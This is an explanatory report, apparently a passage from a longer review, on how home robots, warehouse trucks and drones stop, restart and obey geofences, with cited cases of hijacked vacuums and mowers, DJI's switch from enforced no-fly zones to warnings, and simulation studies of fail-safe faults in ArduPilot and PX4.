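Resuming is the less certain part. The vacuum can detect that its battery is full, but it may not detect what else has changed in the two hours it spent charging. Someone may have put a baby to bed or knocked over a plant. Quiet hours set by the owner can keep the vacuum from running while the baby sleeps. If its sensors miss the spilled soil, it will make a mess but won't injure anyone, so designers can reasonably let a vacuum restart without the owner's approval.

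### When the maker's server goes away

Many home robots rely on their maker's servers for maps, schedules and app commands. The robot vacuum maker Neato Robotics closed in 2023, and its parent company Vorwerk promised to keep the servers running for five years. Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025) told owners on 6 October 2025 that the company was phasing out the servers because the old system could no longer meet newer cybersecurity requirements. The shutdown came about three years early, according to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*, and owners lost app control, cleaning schedules and mapping.

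After the shutdown, the vacuums could still clean the whole house at the press of a button on the robot. But Vacuum Wars lists no-go zones among the functions that depended on the servers, so owners lost the restrictions they had set. A fail-safe design would disable cleaning and keep the restrictions, or at least store a copy of the restrictions on the robot. For a vacuum the harm is small, since the owner can close a door. Owners of some other brands can replace the maker's servers with local software such as Valetudo's *Cloud replacement for vacuum robots enabling local-only operation*, which keeps a robot working after its maker ends support.

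An iLife A11 vacuum failed in the opposite way. Its owner, the engineer Harishankar, had blocked it from sending data to the maker. According to Tom's Hardware, the vacuum ran normally at the service centre, where technicians reset its software, but stopped working again once back on his home network. Harishankar concluded that "someone—or something" had sent a kill command, but could not tell whether it was a deliberate punishment or an automatic check. He got the vacuum running offline with his own hardware and code.

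A vacuum that won't run endangers nobody, so the A11 ended up in a safe state, but its owner lost the ability to restart it. If the cause was an automatic check, the vacuum was treating contact with the maker's server as a heartbeat signal and responding to its absence by stopping permanently, which would be extreme for any machine and strange for a vacuum.

### Outsiders at the controls

A connection that lets owners and makers send commands may also let strangers send them. In 2024 an attacker took physical control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities and shouted obscenities through their speakers, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). In El Paso, the abuse from one vacuum continued until its owners unplugged it. Before the attacks, researchers had shown that the four-digit PIN protecting the video feed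 and remote control could be bypassed. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* explains that only the app checked the PIN, so neither the robot nor the server would have rejected a command that bypassed the app. Ecovacs said it had fixed this flaw, and it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal disclosed a much broader failure, which he had found while trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his vacuum's credentials also gave him access to the cameras, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. TechRadar reports that he could control them too. Azdoufal reported the flaw through a journalist instead of using it. DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January,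 and it sent out fixes on 8 and 10 February.

The most serious interruptibility problem involves Yarbo, whose yard robots can mow, blow leaves or clear snow. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that he could take over these robots from Germany. Every robot had the same built-in administrator password, and an attacker could re-arm a mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). An attacker could therefore have re-armed the mower remotely while the person who pressed the button was reaching under it.

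The evidence for the released latch is weaker than the evidence for the takeover. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, the journalist Hollister (2026) attributes the claim about the stop button to Makris. The two of them demonstrated only that Makris could drive the 200-pound machine onto Hollister's chest, in reverse and with the blades off. Yarbo (2026) accepted the core technical findings as accurate, but its statement does not mention the emergency stop.

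Makris also found that owners could not remove Yarbo's remote-access software, because the robot restored it. Yarbo said a file-monitoring feature replaced important files if someone accidentally deleted or damaged them. The feature also reversed deliberate deletions, so a safeguard meant to keep the robot working could override an owner's decision without anyone intending it to.

Yarbo has since given each robot its own credentials and now lets users send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use. This should keep strangers out, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should be able to release a pressed stop button remotely. An owner who releases it from indoors could do as much harm as a hacker if a child is kneeling beside the mower. A button that physically disconnects the blade motor, and that people can release only by hand at the mower, would remove the problem whatever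 the software does.

### Warehouse robots: one truck, one zone or the whole fleet

Driverless warehouse trucks can be far heavier than household robots, but the businesses that use them control the places where they work. SIST's *Industrial trucks* (2020) sets out the scope of ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for these trucks. The standard covers vehicles whose safe operation does not depend on an operator, and it includes instructions for preparing the area where they run. It excludes trucks meant for areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards. A warehouse can train everyone who comes in, but a mower's designer has to allow for people who haven't been trained, such as a neighbour's child.

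Two interruptions have separate clauses in the contents of ISO (2020): the emergency stop, and the detection of people in the truck's path. For the second, trucks commonly use a laser scanner that watches a protective field, an area in front of the truck. If anything enters the field, the truck brakes. The field has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance,

*s* = *v* *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

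where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time of the scanner and brakes, and *a* the deceleration. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², the truck needs 1.2 metres. At 3 m/s it needs 3.9 metres. If a heavy load or a wet floor halves the braking, a truck moving at 1.5 m/s needs 1.95 metres, and a field of 1.2 metres lets it hit a person that it detected in time. Like a drone's fixed battery percentage, a fixed protective field is right for only some conditions.

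The truck's safety functions depend on one another. Even a perfect scanner, for example, is of little use if the brakes are worn. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, maps the links between detecting people, braking, speed control, steering, load handling and the emergency stop. The standard sets how reliable each function must be based on the hazards involved.

When the person steps out of the scanner's field, the truck can often drive on by itself. Under the usual principle for automatic safeguards, the stop lasts until conditions are safe again, and a person has to confirm the restart only if the risk assessment requires it. This works for someone crossing an aisle, because the scanner can detect that they have gone.

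Restarting automatically once the protective fields are clear works less well when someone enters a robots-only area to pick up a fallen box. That person may be behind a shelf, out of every scanner's view, so clear fields don't show that the area is empty. The safer design stops the whole zone before the person enters and keeps it stopped until someone confirms that everyone has left. Factories have long done this by having each worker who goes in hang a personal padlock on the power switch, so nobody can restart the machinery until all the workers have removed theirs.

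Designers have to decide in advance which section of machinery an emergency stop button controls. ISO 13850 calls this section the button's span of control. A button that stops one truck barely disturbs the warehouse, but it doesn't help someone threatened by a second truck. A fleet-wide stop protects everyone at once, but it halts hundreds of tasks, and staff may hesitate to use it. It also makes the reset harder to get right, because nobody standing at the button can see the whole floor.

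### Who may restart the machine

The rules for restarting ground robots vary more with the cause of the interruption than with the type of robot.

| Interruption | Who or what can restart the machine | Does the old task resume by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A vacuum docks with a low battery | The vacuum, once charged | Yes, on models that recharge and resume |
| A mower hits an obstruction | The mower | Yes, in a new direction |
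| A mower loses and regains its boundary signal | The mower, after a start-up procedure | It may |
| A warehouse truck detects a person in its path | The truck, unless the risk assessment requires a reset | Often |
| Someone presses a mower's stop button | A person, using two actions, a code or a series of prompts | No |
| Someone presses an emergency stop under ISO 13850 | A person, with a reset and then a start command | No |
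| An electronic fault slows the stopping of a mower's blades | A person, for one attempt, or a technician | No |

A machine can often restart itself after a sensor stops it, but if a person stopped it, a person has to restart it. The best argument for this division is that the machine can check whether the condition that triggered a sensor has cleared, but can't detect why someone pressed a button. A vacuum can measure its own battery, and a mower can detect that its bump sensor has sprung back. But someone might press the button because of a child on the lawn, a strange noise or a change of mind, and the machine's sensors may not detect any of these. It also makes sense to require a person to restart the machine after a fault, because a machine with faulty electronics can't reliably check whether it has recovered.

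Lifting is a borderline case. A person may well have lifted the mower, but a tree root can lift it too, and the sensor detects only that the mower has left the ground. As a compromise, the European standard lets the mower drive away with its blades stopped.

Restarting a machine is also different from resuming its old task. The ISO rules on resetting keep a machine still until someone starts it, but they don't specify what it does next. If an owner stops a mower heading for a flower bed and it continues on the same path after they enter the PIN, the stop has only delayed the damage. Starting over avoids this but repeats work already done. For example, a Neato vacuum without its server can only clean the whole house again. A simple improvement would be to ask the person restarting the machine whether it should continue or begin something new.

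### When stopping in place is not enough

A stopped ground robot needs no energy to stay where it is, so stopping in place is a good default. It works even when the robot can't determine its position, has lost its communication link and has little battery left.

Stopping fails when the robot's position is the hazard. Hollister, lying under the Yarbo, needed the machine to back off, because even a perfect emergency stop would have left it on his chest. ISO 13850 lets an emergency stop trigger other actions, including reversing, where they reduce the risk of harm. The mower standard likewise requires a mower that has hit something to move away from it.

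Doorways and fire routes pose a different problem because the danger there is fire rather than the truck itself. A truck stopped in a fire door may keep it from closing, and one stopped in a narrow aisle may block the way out. A fleet-wide stop during a fire could obstruct many doors and aisles at once. ISO's rule that the stop must not impair fire suppression or the release of trapped people covers part of the problem, but the designer still has to work out where the trucks will stop.

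One solution is to keep the two commands separate. An emergency stop should halt a truck where it is, since whoever presses it is probably worried about that truck. A fire alarm could instead make each truck move clear of doorways and escape routes, while still braking for people, and then switch off. A truck needs working navigation and power to do this, so one that has lost either will still stop where it is. Staff then have to move it by hand. If its brakes clamp shut without power, they can move it only if the maker has fitted a manual release and someone nearby knows where to find it.

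## Geofences and who may overrule them

A mower's boundary keeps it on its owner's lawn, but a drone's geofence usually protects strangers, such as the crew of a plane fighting a wildfire. The pilot may see no danger and may even have official permission to fly in the restricted area. The designer has to decide whether the pilot can then override the geofence.

### How a geofence stops a drone

A drone with a geofence keeps comparing its estimated position with a stored map, and it responds when it comes too close to a boundary or crosses one. Without a position estimate, the map is useless. Hollister's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* quotes Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, as saying that a pilot could wrap the drone's satellite receiver in tin foil and fly anywhere. Preventing takeoff without a satellite fix could close that gap, but it would ground drones that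 work indoors or under bridges.

The map can also be out of date. Airports rarely move, so a drone can store their boundaries for years. But the FAA sets temporary flight restrictions around wildfires at short notice, and Welsh says a drone receives them only if its pilot connects to the internet.

The margin gives the drone room to stop, like a warehouse truck's protective field. For a multicopter, PX4 recommends placing the second, inner fence at least

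*v*² / (2*a*)

inside the outer one, where *v* is the drone's top speed and *a* is its deceleration. A drone flying at 12 m/s that slows by 3 m/s every second needs 24 metres. At 20 m/s it needs 67 metres, and a tailwind or a position error adds to either figure. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so its margin has to be at least the radius of the circle it flies while waiting. PX4 doesn't check that the margin makes sense. If an operator sets one so wide that it leaves no room inside the fence, the drone counts as out of bounds everywhere and its motors won't start.

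PX4 can respond to a geofence breach with the same actions it uses for other failsafes, but it disables flight termination by default because that action is dangerous. With an inner and an outer fence, the pilot can take over after the drone stops at the inner one, but crossing the outer one still triggers the action set for it.

According to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone inside one of DJI's enforced zones could not take off, and one that reached the edge from outside slowed down and hovered. If a drone got inside anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways but could not make it climb.

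### When the boundary blocks a safer course

An automatic landing inside an airport's zone could put the drone on a runway, which might be worse than letting the pilot fly it straight back out. The pilot may also have entered by accident. At Poole in England, for example, wind blew a drone past its distance limit.

A boundary can also block the way home. Suppose a drone takes off on one side of a circular forbidden zone and flies round to the other side. The zone has a radius *r* of 500 metres, and the drone and its home point are each a distance *b* of 750 metres from the centre. The straight route home is 1,500 metres long but crosses the zone. The shortest permitted route follows the edge for part of the way, and its length is

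*L* = 2√(*b*² − *r*²) + *r*(π − 2 arccos(*r*/*b*)),

or about 1,850 metres. At 10 m/s in still air that takes 185 seconds instead of 150. A low-battery trigger that assumed a straight route and allowed no reserve would leave the drone 35 seconds short. If the drone instead flew straight and hovered when it met the boundary, it would use up its charge there and have to land.

PX4 avoids this by planning the return around its fences, and its distance-based battery rule estimates the time along the planned path. However, PX4 doesn't check whether rally points, the alternative landing sites, lie inside the margin. A drone returning to a rally point inside the margin will trigger the inner fence on the way and, by default, hover there.

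Emergency crews may need to fly inside a forbidden zone. Wayne Baker, DJI's public safety integration director, told Hollister that police and fire agencies sometimes ran into DJI's restrictions daily or weekly. He gave the example of an autistic child missing in bad weather, when a crew has no time to apply for an unlock. Neither he nor Welsh could cite a case in which a delay had led to a death or injury, though Baker thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced someone's chances.

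### From enforced zones to warnings

DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when few formal rules for consumer drones existed, according to DJI (2025). The company extended it after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. Kedmey (2015) reported that a mandatory update would disable DJI drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and fence off more than 10,000 airports.

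Under the enforced system, a pilot who wanted to fly in a no-fly zone had to apply to DJI, wait for an employee to review the application and then obtain an unlocking licence. Welsh said DJI did its best to process applications within an hour. Even a pilot with instant approval from the FAA had to wait for DJI.

DJI then handed the decision to pilots, one region at a time. In January 2024 it replaced the enforced zones with warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and DJI scheduled the rest of the EU for January 2025. In the United States the change took effect on 13 January 2025. Where drones used to be blocked, pilots now get an alert they can dismiss, and the map uses the FAA's data.

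DJI's main reason was that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies. It also argued that manual unlocking delayed businesses and rescue crews, and that its old airport zones, which followed an international standard, did not always match the FAA's. Welsh estimated that about half of urban areas in the United States lie inside controlled airspace. A roof surveyor there might get permission to fly for a fixed period and lose the job while waiting for DJI's approval. Welsh said the work of reviewing applications had been growing exponentially, but denied that saving money was the focus.

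Critics replied that DJI had given up a protection that worked. In *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*, by Rivas, the San Diego lawyer Brett Schreiber called a warning "the least-effective option" and said that DJI had the technology to stop such flights but was choosing not to. DJI points to Remote ID, a broadcast that works like a licence plate, as a better way to enforce the rules. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) noted that pilots of drones under 250 grams can switch it off. Among heavier drones, only about half of those registered for commercial use complied with Remote ID by mid-April 2025, according to Commercial UAV News.

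The FAA declined to comment on DJI's change when Rivas asked, saying only that it "does not require geo-fencing from drone manufacturers". Welsh said regulators in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom had never really expressed an opinion either way, and that none had directly asked DJI to remove the zones.

DJI treats the lack of a geofencing mandate as a sign that regulators preferred other methods. Hollister suggested to Welsh that regulators might have seen no need for one while the largest maker already had geofences. Welsh rejected this because it would leave other makers' drones free to fly anywhere. He may be right that this would have been poor policy, but regulators could still have reasoned that way. Experts cited in The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* want the FAA to consider requiring geofences from every manufacturer.

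### The Los Angeles collision

On 9 January 2025, a man in Santa Monica launched a DJI drone from the top of a car park to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it, and it struck a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane carrying two crew. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the FAA had prohibited drone flights in the area, and the impact left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the plane's left wing. The plane landed safely but was out of action for four days, and firefighting flights stopped for 30 minutes. A judge later sentenced the pilot to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

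The collision happened four days before DJI's change in the United States, so the change can't have caused it. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofencing and it had failed, according to *The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty*. Welsh said DJI had put a self-unlocking zone over the fires, which a pilot could open without waiting for approval. He argued that a hard lock might have hampered firefighters' drones while failing to stop sightseers who had not connected to the internet. It isn't clear whether this drone had received the restriction. The case is therefore evidence that the old system protected temporary zones poorly, but it shows little about how well the permanent zones around airports worked.

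### What happened after the change

The best evidence on warnings comes from before the policy, when DJI still had four kinds of zone. Wallace and colleagues used a DJI detection device to record 258 drone flights around Tampa, Florida, over 19 days.

| Zone | What the drone did | Flights detected inside |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Blocked flight | 0 |
| Authorization | Blocked flight until the pilot overrode it | 2 |
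| Enhanced Warning | Warned, and flew on if the pilot acknowledged it | 129 |
| Warning | Displayed a notice | 227 |

Some zones overlap, so the last two rows count some flights twice. The researchers concluded that geofences work only if they restrict flight in some way. The result matters because DJI has since turned its Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones. But the counts aren't adjusted for how much of the city each kind of zone covered, or how many people wanted to fly there. Some of the 129 flights may have been legal. The study casts doubt on whether warnings deter many pilots, but it doesn't establish how many flights the hard zones prevented.

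The US Forest Service (2026) counted 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, the year of DJI's change, and 184 of them were at the Palisades and Eaton fires. Rivas reported 168 incursions at those two fires before the change took effect. If the counts are comparable, about three quarters of the year's sightings came while the geofences were still in place, so the change cannot explain most of them.

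The count for 2026 is hard to interpret too. DroneXL (2026) put the Forest Service's total at 67 incursions by late August. The sheriff in Spokane County, Washington, reported 26 on 2 August alone, so one day at one group of fires may account for more than a third of the national total. Official counts also differ for 2025, with Utah Public Radio (2026), citing the National Interagency Fire Center, giving 53 instead of 218, perhaps because the two bodies define an incursion differently.

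Reported drone sightings near airports show no obvious surge since the change. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) counts 601 sightings in April to June 2026, up from 320 in the previous three months. That rise is probably seasonal, since April to June 2025 had 617. Both years came after the change, so comparing them doesn't show its effect. The article's only figure from before the change is 382 for the last quarter of 2019, compared with 304 for the last quarter of 2025. This is weak evidence against a large increase, because much else changed in those six years and many sightings are doubtful. In June 2026, for example, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone near New York's JFK airport, but an inspection found no damage.

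Remote ID signals avoid the problem of mistaken sightings. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, used them to check whether drones near airports stayed below the limits on the FAA's altitude maps. In the study, which ended before DJI's change, 48% of such flights at Daytona Beach and 26% at Terre Haute went above the limit. Its researchers said the change's effect was unknown but predicted more incursions. A follow-up with data to November 2025 put the figure at 58%, according to DroneXL (2026), but it covered 64 locations, so the difference could come from the choice of places.

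DJI said the change in Europe had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures. This evidence is not enough to separate the policy's effect from the effects of the weather, the number of fires, the growth in drone use or how carefully people report sightings. The effect of this change is also hard to isolate because American users received the new maps only when they went online and accepted the update, so the update did not reach every drone on the same day. DJI also makes more than 96% of the drones detected in the follow-up study, which leaves very few from other makers for comparison.

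Europe is more likely to provide an answer because DJI changed its geofencing in different countries at different times. Researchers could count flights inside the old restricted zones in France and Finland before and after the French change in January 2024. If flights rose by 30% in France and by 20% in Finland, where the fences were still in place, the change would account for roughly 10 percentage points of the French increase. The study would need detection data from both countries and would have to end before DJI changed the Finnish geofences in June.

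### Who should hold the key

DJI is right that geofences never stopped a determined wrongdoer, but many pilots who cause trouble are merely careless. According to his lawyer, the Los Angeles pilot wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down. If his drone had stopped in the air with a message about firefighting planes, he might well have turned back.

Welsh also compared drones to a Cessna, which goes wherever its pilot steers it. But a recreational drone pilot needs much less training than a licensed Cessna pilot and, unlike that pilot, is safe on the ground in a collision, while the people at risk have no say in the flight. That is a good reason for a drone to block its operator's commands in some places. The case is strongest near runways, where a collision could kill many people and the map is reliable, and much weaker for a low flight over a roof several miles away. DJI considered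 keeping a few sensitive zones but decided against it on the principle that any enforced zone takes responsibility away from the operator. When Hollister pointed out that military bases have fences, Baker answered that the sites, not carmakers, build those fences.

If some zones stay locked, the manufacturer is a poor choice to decide who may unlock them. DJI's staff could not know as much about a rescue as the crew or as much about local air traffic as the FAA, and pilots had to wait for DJI's review after waiting for official approval. Letting pilots unlock zones themselves removes that extra wait but leaves everyone else dependent on their judgment. Pilots must at least take a deliberate step to unlock a zone, and the system can record who did it.

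The aviation authority seems a better choice to control geofence unlocking, provided it can answer quickly. Welsh said that reviewing unlock requests would be an enormous burden on any regulator. Yet the FAA already approves many flights near airports automatically, and it processed 688,716 authorisations in the first eleven months of 2025, according to DroneXL. If that approval also unlocked the drone, the roof surveyor would wait for only one permission, and the geofence would still stop pilots without approval.

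Emergency crews would need a way to unlock geofences without the internet, since a disaster may have cut it off. DJI tried approving agencies in advance, but Baker said problems remained when pilots moved to another area or changed logins. Storing the approval on an agency's aircraft would avoid both problems, though a stolen drone would still have the approval. Recording each use for later review would discourage misuse without delaying a search.

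Nobody should need authorization to stop a drone. A geofence can keep a drone out of a zone and still let the pilot turn it around, hover or land at any time. DJI's automatic landing went further and took away the pilot's control of altitude.

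## Controlled tests of fail-safe software and safety sensors

Manuals describe what a drone or mower should do when something fails, but researchers have to cause the failure to find out whether it does. Several groups have done this in simulation with the open-source drone autopilots ArduPilot and PX4, and one of them repeated some of its tests in real flights. Wildlife researchers have run a simpler test on robotic mowers, driving them toward dead hedgehogs.

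### Why fallback code is hard to test

The code that flies a drone between waypoints runs on every mission, so its faults tend to show up quickly, but the code that handles a failed compass may not run for years. When it does run, the drone is already in an abnormal state, which the programmers had to guess in advance. The drone may be close to the ground or in the middle of a turn, and its estimate of its own position may be wrong.

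Failures can also combine. Ten independent conditions, such as a lost link or a low battery, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations if each is either present or absent. If each can begin at any of ten moments in a flight, or not occur at all, there are 11¹⁰ combinations, or about 26 billion. Simulating them one after another, at 80 seconds per flight, would take about 66,000 years.

Testing only pairs of conditions is manageable. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and if each condition can start at ten different moments, testing every combination takes 45 × 10 × 10 = 4,500 flights, or 100 hours. Pairwise testing would miss any fault that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

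Real autopilots have far more than ten inputs. ArduPilot's multicopter software has more than 4,000 settings and simulation variables, plus 164 commands, according to *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Testers can run only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and the studies differ mainly in how they choose that fraction. PX4's browser simulator is not enough for this testing because it shows only which action the software will choose, not whether the drone can carry it out. Several of the worst faults occur in carrying out the action.

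### Failing a sensor at the wrong moment

Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, looked for faults when a drone changes flight mode, for example from returning to landing. They reasoned that developers often write fallback code with one mode in mind. Their tool flies a simulated quadcopter around a 20-metre square, records when the mode changes, then repeats the flight with sensors disabled near those moments. It reports a problem if the drone crashes or deviates from its normal behaviour by more than fault-free flights differ from one another.

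In one ArduPilot crash, the drone's motion sensors failed at the end of a landing, when it was less than 2 metres above the ground. The software correctly detected the failure and started a return home. Without motion sensors, the drone had to estimate its height from satellite positioning, and it crashed because that is too imprecise for a change of altitude so close to the ground. If the software had checked the drone's height before starting the return, it could have let the landing finish.

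The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. Taylor and colleagues estimated that random testing would need nearly 10 hours to be 98% sure of triggering this fault. Their method took an hour. In total, they found ten previously unknown faults, six in ArduPilot and four in PX4, and developers had reproduced two of them by publication.

As a check, the researchers put five repaired faults back into the code, and the tool caught them all. One fault appeared only after two failures in sequence. PX4 could handle either losing satellite positioning or having a battery failure, but if it lost positioning and the battery then failed, the drone flew away.

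Taylor and colleagues also reviewed 215 faults reported to the two projects between 2016 and 2019. Mishandled sensor failures accounted for 20% of all faults but 40% of those that crashed the drone. Developers had often chosen a default action, such as returning home, assuming the drone could still do it.

The tests covered only the simplest kind of sensor failure, in which the sensor stops sending data and the software receives an error. A sensor that keeps reporting a wrong value is harder to detect. The simulated weather was also calm, so the real number of faults of this kind is probably higher.

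### Testing software against written rules

Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, turned requirements from the documentation into 56 rules that a computer can check, then searched in simulation for settings, commands and weather conditions that would break them. After each change, their tool calculates how close the drone is to breaking a rule and uses the result to choose the next change. To test a rule that a failsafe must start when the engine is hotter than 100 °C, for example, the tool favours changes that heat the engine, then checks whether the failsafe has started.

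According to ArduPilot's documentation, a drone should release its parachute only if its motors are armed, it is not in either of two acrobatic modes, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum height. Kim and colleagues found that the software did not check the first three conditions properly. A simulated drone released its parachute while climbing and crashed.

Researchers found 156 previously unknown faults in the autopilots ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi in 48 hours of testing. Developers confirmed 106 and had patched nine by publication. Changes to settings alone could cause 77% of the violations, so an owner could make a drone unsafe just by entering a bad value.

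A drone's parachute can also fail to deploy because the software sets too many conditions. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) describes a controller that withheld the parachute when the battery was critically low, because the drone did not meet an altitude rule. In a simplified model of the controller, this happened in 80 of 200 test runs, and in none of 200 after a patch. An altitude rule is reasonable, since a parachute needs height to open. But a drone about to lose power may have no better option, so adding conditions to a fallback action doesn't always make it safer.

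This kind of testing also depends on writing the right rules. One rule, reproduced in *SAFLITE* (2024), requires the failsafe for lost satellite positioning to start once the signal has been missing for a set number of seconds. Kim and colleagues' list of faults includes a drone that broke this rule while circling a point. But a drone would satisfy the rule even if it started the failsafe on time and then flew into a hillside.

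Wang and colleagues looked for faulty calculations instead of broken rules. They give the example of a bug that ArduPilot's developers had already fixed. The software tracked progress with a reference point that moved along the planned route at no less than 10% of its normal rate, even when wind held the drone back. When the point reached a waypoint, the software recorded the waypoint as reached, even though the drone could still be hundreds of metres away.

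Their tool found 87 faults, 78 of them new, and PGFuzz had missed 79 of the 87. The small overlap suggests that many faults remain undiscovered, although the two tools were designed to find different things.

### Stop commands that had no effect in tests

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested what happens when a person interrupts a drone. They used Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that their group at the University of Notre Dame had developed over eight years. It runs on a separate onboard computer and sends commands to PX4. Both programs track what the drone is doing, and their records can differ.

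The researchers ran 11,160 simulated flights over 248 hours, sending commands such as land, return or switch to manual control at varying moments. They traced the 77 failed flights to 11 apparent faults, three of which were mistakes in the test's pass-or-fail criteria. Of the eight real faults, seven concerned mode changes and one was in PX4 itself.

In one controlled test, a drone did not respond when the pilot tried to take control during takeoff. The drone takes off in a basic stabilising mode, and the onboard computer takes over the steering a moment later. Requests for control made before that change had no effect. The researchers repeated the test 20 times for each of three ranges of delay. Requests made within the first second always failed, as did 65% of those made between one and five seconds. All later requests worked, so a pilot who tested the manual override only in mid-flight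 would have concluded that it was reliable.

The drone also ignored a command to return home during takeoff. The researchers classed this as a missing requirement, because nobody had specified what the drone should do in that case. They concluded that it should land.

The researchers then tried six of the eight faults on a real drone, leaving out one that would have been unsafe and one that needed satellite interference they couldn't control. Four of the six occurred again. In one test, the drone was told to land from a hover. It started to descend, then broke off the landing and flew on to its next waypoint. In another, it switched back and forth between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

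The two faults that did not recur both involved geofences. In simulation, the drone ignored the pilot's request for control after crossing a boundary, or delayed it until after landing, but the real drone responded correctly. The real geofence also tended to trigger earlier than expected. A geofence may therefore work in practice despite failing in simulation, and presumably the reverse could also happen.

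In 18 months of normal development, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the Drone Response team had found only one of the eight faults. The team tested only its own system, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere. But the result shows that a great deal of ordinary flying can leave the code for interruptions almost untested.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, found a similar fault in PX4's own pause command. One part of PX4 records the operator's pause request, and another steers the drone. If the two get out of sync, the steering part keeps the old waypoint as its target. The operator then sees that the drone has switched to hold mode, but it keeps flying towards the waypoint. This false confirmation is worse than a visibly rejected command, because the operator has no reason to try another control. The fault is also easy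 to miss in testing, because it occurs only when the two parts run in a particular order.

The same study found that PX4 does not consistently check a new home point against its no-fly zones. If an operator moves the home point into such a zone during a flight, a later return can take the drone into it. In another case, a drone in a narrow gap between two no-fly zones drifted into one, and the recovery action pushed it into the other. The drone could go back and forth between them until someone took over.

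Liang and colleagues used AI agents built on language models to read the code, propose 428 possible faults, write simulator tests and examine the flight logs. The system set aside 235 proposals that needed hardware the simulator lacked. It tested the other 193 and reported 147 as likely faults. Two human experts rejected 40 of these and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105. In a separate trial on 50 logs, the agent that examines logs missed 6 of 25 known faults, so some of the proposals it dismissed may have been real faults.

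### What developers confirmed and fixed

| Study | Faults found | Confirmation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 10 | Developers reproduced 2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 156 | Developers confirmed 106 and patched 9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 87 | Developers confirmed 16 for fixing |
| Chambers and colleagues | 8 | The system's lead architect reviewed them; the team had fixed 1 independently |
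| Liang and colleagues | 105 | The researchers' experts checked them; the paper reports no response from developers |

The repair figures date from publication, and developers may have fixed more since. Writing the patches is probably not the main obstacle. *PGPATCH* (2022) reports that its automatic repair tool correctly fixed 258 of 297 faults in autopilot software and took 12.5 minutes on average to create each patch. Developers still have to agree on what the drone should do in each case, as the return command during takeoff shows.

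None of these studies measures how often the faults occur in use. Chambers and colleagues recorded 77 failures in 11,160 flights (0.7%), but they chose conditions likely to cause trouble. The rate could be far lower in ordinary flying, or higher for an operator who often interrupts takeoffs.

### Mowers that drove over hedgehogs

A robotic mower that runs into an animal should turn away or stop its blades. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested whether 18 models would do so when they encountered hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. Each mower approached four carcasses, from a juvenile under 200 grams to a large adult, in three positions each, for a total of 216 tests.

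No mower avoided a carcass without touching it, not even the models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. None detected the juveniles, though most of these were small enough to pass under the blades without visible injury. The researchers left the 36 tests on juveniles out of their analysis. In the other 180 tests, the mower bumped into the carcass, detected it and turned away 107 times, and drove over it 73 times.

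When a mower drives over something, its front lifts, and a sensor should then stop the blades as a second safeguard. In 28 of the 73 cases, the hedgehog carcass had at most a few cut spines. In the other 45, the blades wounded it, and some of the wounds would have killed a live hedgehog instantly.

Two of the mowers depended heavily on that second safeguard. A Stiga Autoclip 530 SG and a Honda Miimo HRM 3000 each drove over all nine carcasses that counted, but the Stiga wounded two and the Honda eight. A Gardena Sileno Life turned away in all ten of its tests, so it never needed the second safeguard. All three could stop their blades, but how well a stop function works depends on the sensor that triggers it.

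Even a working sensor may stop the blades too late to protect a small animal. Husqvarna told the researchers that the top speeds of its mowers range from 21 to 39 metres per minute. The European standard allows two seconds for the blades to stop. A mower that kept moving at 21 metres per minute would travel 70 centimetres in that time, about three times the length of an adult hedgehog.

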